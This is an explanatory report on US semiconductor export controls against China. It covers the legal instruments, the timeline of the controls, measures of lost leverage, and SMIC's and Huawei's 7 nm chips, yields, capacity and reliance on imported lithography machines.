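# How fast US chip export controls lose their hold as China builds its own chip industry

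## What the controls deny and how leverage can decay

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain products, parts, services or know-how to foreign buyers, or allow it only under license. Since 2018 the United States has used them to keep China from getting the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the important toolmakers outside America, joined in 2023. China had already set out to build its own chip industry. In 2014 its government adopted a policy that aimed at a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). This effort to replace foreign chips, tools and materials with domestically developed ones is usually called indigenization.

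An export control immediately denies Chinese buyers a technology. It also leaves Chinese suppliers with fewer foreign competitors at home and gives Beijing a reason to pay whatever a substitute costs. The controls may therefore lose leverage over time, and may themselves speed up that loss. Leverage decays when a control denies less than it once did, or when a threat to cut supply can achieve less.

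### Making an AI accelerator

The dispute centers on AI accelerators, chips built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual point of comparison, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. An accelerator, though commonly called a chip, is a package of several pieces of silicon. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, whose thousands of fine wires connect them.

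Making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, and no single country can do all of it, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Engineers first lay out the circuit in electronic design automation (EDA) software. The design company, which often owns no factory, then sends the files to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs.

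The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Deposition tools lay down a thin film. A lithography machine prints a pattern by shining light onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Etching tools cut that pattern into the film below, cleaning tools strip off the leftover photoresist, and polishing tools flatten the surface. The foundry repeats these steps for every layer, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. Packaging firms then slice the wafer into dies, test them and assemble the finished product. Memory makers produce HBM separately by stacking dies of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory.

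Lithography largely decides how fine a chip's circuits can be. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, called a process node, in nanometers, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors but no longer matches any literal length. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The older method, immersion DUV, sends deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. It can reach 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips only by multipatterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. That costs more and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Chinese foundries have only the older machines, but SMIC, the largest, has used them to make 7 nm chips.

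The table shows who leads at each step. The percentages are shares of world equipment revenue in 2024, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated from industry data.

| Step | Leaders | China |
|---|---|---|
| Design and EDA software | US: Nvidia and AMD in accelerators, Synopsys and Cadence in software | Huawei designs its own accelerators |
| Foundry production | Taiwan: TSMC | SMIC, several years behind |
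| Lithography tools | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 4% at most |
| Dry etching tools | US 59%, Japan 29% | 11% |
| Deposition tools | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung; US: Micron | CXMT, in early production |
| Tools for advanced packaging | US 65%, Japan 15% | 7% |

This concentration makes the controls possible. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Global semiconductor market shares* (2022) counts more than 50 chokepoints in the supply chain, places where one region holds over 65% of the world market. A few governments can cut off supply at most of the chokepoints that matter for AI.

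### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the US chip export controls. Three of its instruments come up repeatedly.

The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities US officials judge contrary to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a license to ship them controlled goods. A listing is much weaker than an embargo. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. A listing also does not cover firms that BIS has not named. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed its dealings with US suppliers.

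Many of the controlled goods never pass through the United States, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to a foreign-made item if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from a factory that uses American production equipment. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, explains plainly how the rule applies to AI chips. BIS aimed an expanded version at Huawei in 2020, which cut the company off from TSMC. All high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, so the rule can cover all of them.

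The controls restrict know-how as well as goods. Since October 2022, the US-persons rule has forbidden Americans to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants without a license. The rule covers green card holders as well as citizens, as Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, and companies had to suspend some of their activities in China immediately.

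### The main controls in order

- **April 2018:** the Commerce Department forbids US firms to supply ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, then lifts the ban in July after a settlement.
- **May 2019:** BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **2019:** the Dutch government withholds the license that ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to SMIC.
- **December 2020:** BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List, with the strictest terms for the most advanced nodes.
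- **October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China as a whole, and adds the US-persons rule.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the limits to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had modified to fall just under the 2022 thresholds.
- **December 2024:** BIS restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools, widens the foreign direct product rule and adds 140 firms to the Entity List.

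The allied rules came between the American packages of October 2022 and October 2023. Caixin Global's *Export restriction timeline* (2025) dates Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment to July 2023 and the Dutch licensing requirement to September 2023. In December 2024 Washington offered exemptions to countries whose controls matched its policy, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

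The EUV restriction has the fewest gaps of all these controls. David Sacks, as President Trump's special adviser on AI, called it "the single most important export control" on semiconductors, in a post that California Insider's *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* quotes. But toolmakers kept selling China large quantities of highly capable equipment that the rules did not class as advanced, including ASML's DUV machines, as the House Select Committee on the CCP complains in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Any assessment of how long a control held therefore also needs to consider how much it covered.

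Policy has both loosened and tightened since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. That summer BIS allowed some Nvidia sales to China that it had stopped in the spring. The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, tightens controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips rented in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia,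 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

### What the controls are for

US officials have said the controls aim to limit what China's military and AI developers can do with advanced chips, and to slow the growth of a Chinese industry that could make such chips itself. In 2022, they changed how much they wanted to slow that industry. Before then, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), Washington refused exports that were likely to serve military purposes or would weaken its ability to keep an advantage in cutting-edge technologies with possible military uses. This policy let Chinese firms advance as long as American firms stayed ahead.

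In a speech three weeks before the October 2022 rules, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan dropped the old "sliding scale" approach, which had required the United States to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* interprets the October rules as an attempt to slow Chinese development dramatically, or even freeze it.

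The change makes it harder to judge whether the controls are working. Anyone can check for a two-generation lead, but analysts have to choose their own number to measure a lead that is meant to be "as large as possible."

### Four measures of decay

Analysts have supplied several, and they can point in opposite directions.

The localization rate is the share of a country's purchases of a product that comes from domestic makers. Chinese planners tend to set targets for this rate, but it does not measure how much the country buys in total. CSET instead reports world market share. CSET's data do not show where each sale took place, and it warns that market share is a lagging indicator that cannot be used to judge what a particular firm's tools can do.

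Absolute output is how much domestic chipmakers produce. Counting chips is misleading when they differ greatly in power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, each with the on-paper computing power of one Nvidia H100. The conversion leaves out memory and software, and Huawei's software is well behind Nvidia's.

The lag in years is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), Khan noted that China was making a small number of 14 nm chips, which put it three generations and six years behind the 5 nm state of the art. The lag depends heavily on whether reaching a generation means making the first working chip or producing in volume.

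The compute gap is the ratio between the AI computing power that two firms or countries produce or own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the main measure because the controls restrict chips mainly to hold back Chinese AI. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but noted that China could still compete with a much smaller total if it brought enough chips together for one laboratory to match the best American ones.

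An invented example shows how the four can differ. Suppose China initially buys 100 units of computing power a year, 80 of them from foreign makers. A rival country then stops all sales. Three years later, China's own makers have tripled their output.

| | Year 0 | Year 3, after the cutoff | Year 3, had imports continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from foreign makers | 80 | 0 | 460 |
| Bought from domestic makers (absolute output) | 20 | 60 | 40 |
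| Total bought | 100 | 60 | 500 |
| Localization rate | 20% | 100% | 8% |
| Lag of best domestic chip | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Bought by the rival country | 300 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Compute gap | 3 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

Domestic makers went from a fifth of the market to all of it mostly because the foreign chips left, so the rise in the localization rate does not show that the cutoff failed completely. China's buyers end up with less computing power than they began with, while the rival's purchases have grown sixfold. The gap between the two is ten times as wide, and the lag has not changed.

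The cutoff's effect should be measured against the last column, not the first, because domestic output would have grown from 20 to 40 anyway. The cutoff raised it to 60, half again as much, but left China with 440 fewer units of computing power in that year alone. In this example the controls both accelerated Chinese chipmaking and set Chinese AI back, yet much of the public argument about export controls consists of people asserting one of these effects as if it refuted the other. In reality, nobody can observe the last column. Every claim that controls sped up a Chinese industry relies on a guess about how much the industry would have grown without them, and given China's 2014 plans, that guess cannot be zero.

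Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, but that its 2026 output of computing power will still be less than 4% of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The performance gap can widen even if that lag stays steady, because Nvidia's chips improve so much each year. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the computing power of Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach roughly 17.5 in 2027 with the lag in years hardly changed.

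### Denial and bargaining leverage

All four measures concern denial, which means using export controls to keep a rival less capable than it would otherwise be. A supplier country can also want bargaining leverage, the power to change a rival's behavior by threatening to cut off something it needs or offering to restore it.

ZTE's case shows leverage at full strength. The company depended on American parts, had no substitute, and stopped its main operations within weeks of the 2018 ban. It then paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its leadership and got its supplies back. The threat worked because ZTE had a lot to lose and Washington was willing to resume sales.

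The strength of a threat to cut off supply is roughly the difference between what the foreign supply is worth to the buyer and what the best substitute would be worth. If those values are 100 and 20, the threat has a strength of 80 while trade continues. Once the supplier stops selling, the buyer has already taken the loss and the threat is gone. The supplier can still offer to resume, but by then the buyer is investing in its own version. If the substitute's value rises to 60, the offer is worth 40, and less to a buyer who expects the supplier to stop again. The controls can still deny China technology just as effectively after this leverage shrinks. Chinese chipmakers have never received an EUV machine, so no one can threaten to cut off the supply, but the restriction still keeps the densest chips out of their reach.

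In 2021, Khan proposed that the United States and its allies deny China the tools and materials for making advanced chips but keep selling it the chips themselves for peaceful commercial uses. China would stay dependent on imported chips, so the threat to withhold them from particular users would remain effective. Khan thought the dependence would last, partly because about 65% of Chinese subsidies were going to chip factories, which would need foreign equipment, and only 8% to equipment and materials.

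The October 2022 rules went further and stopped sales of the best AI chips along with the chipmaking tools. CNAS asked that December whether Washington had squandered future leverage over China's AI and weapons programs. There is a good case that it had not, or at least that waiting would also have eroded its leverage, because Chinese firms were already working on substitutes and could have built up stockpiles in the meantime. An explicit threat of controls would only have hurried them.

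Using an export control as a bargaining chip also tends to stop it from denying China the technology. In May 2025 BIS told EDA software makers that they needed licenses to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. The exchange worked, but the curb on Chinese chip design lasted only weeks, and the episode showed that China had chokepoints of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former US officials objected that Washington had long refused to trade national security decisions for commercial concessions.

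### Why the date of advanced AI matters

If the controls delay China now but leave it with a stronger chip industry later, their value depends on when advanced AI arrives. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as replacing the best human researchers, range from a year or two to several decades. If AI of that kind arrives while the compute gap is wide, the United States would have its largest advantage when it mattered most, and a self-sufficient Chinese industry in the 2040s might be an acceptable result. But if that AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, the controls could have lost their effect by then and helped to build the competitor.

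That reasoning assumes that controls hurt most at the start and then fade. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper, argues the opposite. It argues that in the near term China can combine enough smuggled, modified and domestic chips to match the largest American training clusters, which then held about 100,000 processors, but that by 2030 a single leading model could require millions, too many to assemble this way. If the paper is right, a control that looks leaky in its first years may bind later, provided that Chinese factories have not caught up by then. They are catching up much faster in some products than in others.

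## Huawei's phone chips and SMIC's 7 nm production

Huawei's phone business is the most complete case of a Chinese firm losing a technology to US controls and then replacing it with a domestic version. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Both companies designed their own chips and paid TSMC to make them. By 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process.

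### The cut-off and the return

The Entity Listing of May 2019 did little to change this. American chipmakers kept selling Huawei many parts made outside the United States, which the rules did not cover. Huawei replaced other American parts with its own designs, made by foreign foundries. The U.S. Department of Commerce closed this route with an announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, in which Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei was undermining the controls "through an indigenization effort" that was still "dependent on U.S. technologies".

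On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Chips already in production could ship for another 120 days, until September 14, according to the law firm Orrick's *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020). In August the department extended the restrictions on Huawei to any company's chips made with US technology. Huawei had bought heavily in the meantime, and CSIS estimates that it stockpiled about two years' supply.

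The controls still did severe damage to Huawei. Its revenue fell 28.5% in 2021, to 636.8 billion yuan, and revenue from its consumer business fell by nearly half. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019. In 2021 it shipped 35 million, down 81.6% from 2020, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, which shipped 39.8 million phones in 2021, but together the two companies still shipped about 60% fewer phones than Huawei had the year before. Huawei continued to sell flagship phones with Qualcomm processors, but the controls limited those phones to 4G.

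On August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone. SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm process called N+2. The launch came just under three years after TSMC's last legal shipments to Huawei, and a little over four years after the US added Huawei to the Entity List.

Huawei took three years to get a substitute for its TSMC-made flagship phone chips. SMIC made the substitute on a 7 nm process, a full generation behind the 5 nm process used for the Kirin 9000, Huawei's last flagship chip from TSMC, in 2020.

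Huawei's sales have recovered further than its technology. It shipped 46.8 million phones in mainland China in 2025 and led the market for the first time in five years, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026). Its lead was small, with each of the top five brands shipping between 42.8 and 46.8 million. eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* gives total revenue as 880.9 billion yuan, close to the 2020 record of 891 billion. Consumer revenue was 344.5 billion yuan, still roughly 30% below its 2020 level.

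### Printing 7 nm features without EUV

SMIC made the Kirin 9000S with imported immersion DUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. Even when the light passes through water, a single DUV exposure cannot print lines with a pitch (the distance at which they repeat) much below 80 nm. The finest wiring in SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm.

In the simplest form of multipatterning, the machine shifts the pattern slightly between exposures. For its tightest layers SMIC uses a self-aligned version, in which deposition and etching tools do much of the work:

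1. The lithography machine prints a row of lines at a pitch it can manage, and an etching tool cuts them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition tool covers the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, at half the original pitch.
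5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the material underneath.
6. This produces long unbroken stripes, so SMIC needs further exposures to cut them into separate parts.

Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the walls in place of the lines, reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined slices of a Huawei chip under an electron microscope for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart to make silicon ridges 32 nm apart, which form the bodies of the transistors. SMIC also uses quadrupling for the lowest layer of wiring and doubling for the next two. On N6, a TSMC process of about the same density, the lowest layer needs only doubling.

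An EUV machine can print many such layers with a single exposure each. Without it, SMIC needs more masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and more machine time. Its 7 nm process has over 60 layers of lithography, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, also from SemiAnalysis. They assume that one machine can process about 165 wafer layers an hour, half the speed ASML advertises. Running without a break, a machine would process about 119,000 wafer layers a month. Making 30,000 wafers a month requires 1.8 million wafer layers, or about 15 machines, the number they had heard SMIC was installing in its first 7 nm plant. Each additional exposure requires more machines or reduces the number of wafers SMIC can make.

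Extra steps also create more chances for error. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers, and an uneven film makes the final lines uneven. Some chips fail outright, and others work but are too slow or use too much power to sell.

The main limits on SMIC are how many good chips it can make and how much denser it can make them. The extra cost is easier for China to bear. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that making a 5 nm-class chip without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55% to 60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by roughly 20%, before counting lower yields. CSIS calculated that SMIC's entire 7 nm output, at 35,000 wafers a month, would cost Huawei $4.2 billion a year at the $10,000 a wafer that Apple had paid TSMC. The Chinese government has given its chip industry more than $100 billion.

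### SMIC's nodes

TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nm by 2018 without EUV machines, which it added later, so SMIC was using an approach that others had already shown to work. But when the Mate 60 Pro appeared, no major chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV.

| SMIC process | First known product | Million transistors per mm² | Comparable process elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Cryptocurrency-mining chips, by July 2022 | 7 nm-class | |
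| N+2 | Kirin 9000S, August 2023 | 7 nm-class | TSMC N7 |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, late 2025 | 113 | TSMC N6 (108) |
| N+4 | None yet | 138, projected | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | None yet | 164, projected | The less dense version of Intel 18A |

The densities are from Ahmad and Wagner. The N+4 and N+5 figures are SemiAnalysis's projections of what SMIC could do, and SMIC has not published them as targets. Epoch AI similarly expects N+4 to be about 20% denser than N+3.

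N+3 is an improved 7 nm process. TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that it is significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. So five years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei still could not get chips as dense as those it bought in 2020. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, packs about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, twice as many as N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

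The finest wiring on SMIC's N+3 chips is packed more tightly than on the processors Intel now sells from its far more advanced 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner, who put this comparison in their title, call it true but cherry-picked, because a chip's density and speed depend on all its layers. They found Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, made on N+3, about as fast as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores outperformed Huawei's fastest core by 20% on integer calculations while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better designs, so it overstates the weakness of SMIC's process.

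SMIC made N+3's basic circuit blocks about 18% smaller than N+2's by packing the wiring more tightly and by changing the layout, for example by placing an electrical contact directly on top of a transistor. The next steps look harder. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. N+5 would need SMIC to deliver power through the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible on its own, but that together they make N+4 harder than N+3 was.

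SMIC's lag behind TSMC may grow. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018, and SMIC made a 7 nm phone chip in 2023, about five years later (or three or four, counting from SMIC's simpler mining chips). TSMC reached 5 nm in 2020. SMIC's N+4 process would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 in late 2028, which would be a lag of eight years. A phone chip could arrive sooner.

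### Why AI chips are harder to make than phone chips

A process that is good enough for phones may still be poor for AI accelerators, because accelerators use much larger dies. If defects land at random on a wafer and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. Take a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, about the size of the Kirin 9030, and suppose that 70% of them work. Then D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26. An AI chip of 800 square millimeters made on the same line would have a yield of exp(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.

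SMIC does not publish its defect density, and outside estimates differ widely. CSIS's industry sources put its 7 nm yield at roughly 50% in 2023, compared with 76% for TSMC in 2017. Patel, Ahmad and Xie, also in 2023, heard of a defect density of about 0.14, which would mean that more than 80% of phone chips worked. The two figures, both from unnamed sources, may count different things, since a defect density does not count chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power.

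This table shows the formula's results for four defect densities. The lowest density is Patel, Ahmad and Xie's figure for TSMC's N5 and N6, which is about half of SMIC's.

| Die | D = 0.07 (TSMC) | D = 0.14 | D = 0.26 | D = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 91% | 83% | 70% | 50% |
| AI die, 400 mm² | 76% | 57% | 35% | 13% |
| AI die, 665 mm² | 63% | 39% | 18% | 3% |
| AI die, 800 mm² | 57% | 33% | 12% | 2% |

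Raising the defect density from TSMC's level to 0.26 cuts a phone chip's yield by less than a quarter, but it cuts the largest AI die's yield by more than three quarters. Fewer large dies also fit on a wafer, which further raises the cost of each working die. A standard wafer holds about 460 of the phone chips, of which 320 would work at a defect density of 0.26, or about 65 of the 800 mm² dies, of which 8 would work.

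Real AI chips use dies smaller than 800 mm² to improve yield. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, uses two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, because many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the new chip depends much more on SMIC. At a defect density of 0.26 per cm², a wafer would give about 50 working dies of 400 mm², enough for 25 two-die accelerators that each have as much silicon as one 800 mm² die. Huawei can test the dies first and package only the good ones, so this roughly triples the output compared with making single 800 mm² dies. The drawbacks are slower communication between the two halves and a more complicated package, which can also fail.

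The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer usable, and designers include spare cores so that they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. But the formula shows why forecasts of Chinese AI chip output vary so much. Patel, Ahmad and Xie calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could support more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 a year at a 50% yield. At a 12% yield, the same wafers would give fewer than 3 million.

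Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that only a small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies, because small phone processors made better business sense.

### How many wafers

The estimates of advanced capacity disagree by more than a factor of two, even for the present.

| Whose figure | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
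| Nikkei's sources, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm-class | Under 20,000 now; a target of 100,000 in 2027 or early 2028 |
| UBS, cited in February 2026 | All of China, 28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000, so fewer at 7 nm |

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues give the SemiAnalysis figures and call them conservative. The second row is from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The TrendForce article also says that Beijing wants another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. The bank's estimate appears in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

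Some of the gap may come from counting machines that SMIC has installed but doesn't yet run at full rate. The lower figure fits better with what has happened since. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. But in July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. These claims can both be true if SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei but not for the 14 or so other companies seeking capacity. Still, so many firms probably wouldn't be competing for it if SMIC had 60,000 advanced wafers a month to sell.

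SMIC is short of capacity overall. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, had its first $3 billion quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. These company-wide figures include its older processes, so they are better evidence of Chinese demand than of progress at 7 nm.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly joined SMIC in producing 7 nm chips and expects to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TSMC's capacity at 2 nm alone is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Even if China meets its target for 2027, it would have about as many wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm as TSMC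 has at 2 nm, and each Chinese wafer would carry far fewer transistors.

### Did the controls fail or hold?

Two weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote that the sanctions had failed. Judged by Washington's goals, they were right. The US added SMIC to its Entity List in 2020 to block production at 10 nm and below. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules aimed to push China's chipmakers back to technology older than 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice as well as new machines. Eleven months after those rules, SMIC was making 7 nm chips in volume.

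The argument that the controls held is based on how far SMIC lags behind TSMC. SMIC has been making 7 nm-class chips since at least 2022. Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, while TSMC plans to produce 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028.

The first view is about whether China can make a given chip at all, and the second is about how far China lags and how dense its chips are by comparison. Being able to make the chip matters more for phones, radars and telecoms networks, where a working 7 nm chip is often good enough. Lag and density matter more for AI, because developers compete on total computing power and a denser chip provides more of it per wafer and per watt. The controls did poorly as a ban on 7 nm chips but have done much better at keeping Chinese AI developers behind. SemiAnalysis has moved toward the second view. In 2025 Patel,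 Kourabi and colleagues judged the controls effective in limiting Chinese chip production, although mainly because of a shortage of memory.

The Mate 60 Pro is also weak evidence about the controls now in force. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. Japan's equipment controls took effect only a month before the phone appeared, and the Dutch rules took effect afterward. The phone is better evidence about the earlier American rules, which had large gaps.

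### The foreign machines behind the substitute

SMIC made its 7 nm chips in China, but largely on foreign equipment. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant needs.

SMIC bought much of its equipment for 7 nm production before the export controls applied. It was offering 14 nm production by 2019, and chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one of these generations to the next. The company therefore already owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm.

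SMIC also bought tools under license. When BIS listed the company in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any tools fit that description, since the same machines also make older chips, and exporters pointed this out in their applications. In the six months to April 2021, BIS approved more than $100 billion in licenses, of which nearly $42 billion went to SMIC's suppliers. CSIS's sources said BIS began refusing almost all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. Some tools that American companies built in Singapore and Malaysia needed no license.

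Other countries filled much of the gap that remained. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. The Dutch rules still did not cover ASML's NXT:1980 series of immersion machines, which TSMC had used for its own 7 nm production. Such machines also need parts and service from abroad to keep running.

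SMIC may have broken the rules too. Patel, Ahmad and Xie accused it of ordering tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. One of CSIS's sources called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said that rumors of complete machines being diverted were false. Nobody has published proof either way. CSIS also thought Huawei had most likely designed the Kirin 9000S with pirated American software.

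The export controls probably did not create SMIC's 7 nm process, but they probably led SMIC to expand and improve its 7 nm production sooner. SMIC announced the two plants behind the process in 2017 and was already working on N+2 before Huawei lost access to TSMC. That loss gave SMIC a customer it would not otherwise have had, since Huawei had no reason to leave TSMC for a worse process. Huawei brought excellent chip designs and large orders on which SMIC could improve its yields. The later restrictions on AI chips have sent other Chinese designers to SMIC as well.

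The EUV restriction, by contrast, slowed SMIC. ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop a process for them with European laboratories, including imec in Belgium. With those machines, SMIC could plausibly have followed TSMC to 5 nm years ago. Instead, it has spent the time on increasingly elaborate multipatterning.

SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. They argue that controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less as more factories learn these processes. But each new factory will also need its own immersion lithography machines, which China still imports.

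## Lithography machines: imported, domestic and experimental

China relies on foreign suppliers for lithography more than for any other major kind of chipmaking tool. Domestic makers received only 18% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on lithography machines in 2025, mostly for machines used for older chips and for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese factories print their advanced chips on ASML machines. Chinese companies are only now starting to build immersion machines, and an experimental EUV machine in Shenzhen has yet to make a chip.

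### ASML's machines in Chinese factories

Chinese chipmakers, unable to buy EUV machines, spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and China is now thought to have more than 300 running, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. That count may include dry DUV machines, which use no layer of water and print coarser patterns.

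ASML has an estimated 98.7% of the world market for immersion machines. Making advanced chips requires only a small part of the Chinese fleet of 300 machines. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that SMIC needed about 15 machines to make 30,000 7 nm wafers a month. On the same assumptions, the 100,000 wafers a month that China reportedly wants by 2027 or early 2028 would take about 50 machines. If enough of the 300 are suitable immersion models, Chinese chipmakers could reach that target without buying more, by reassigning machines that now make older chips.

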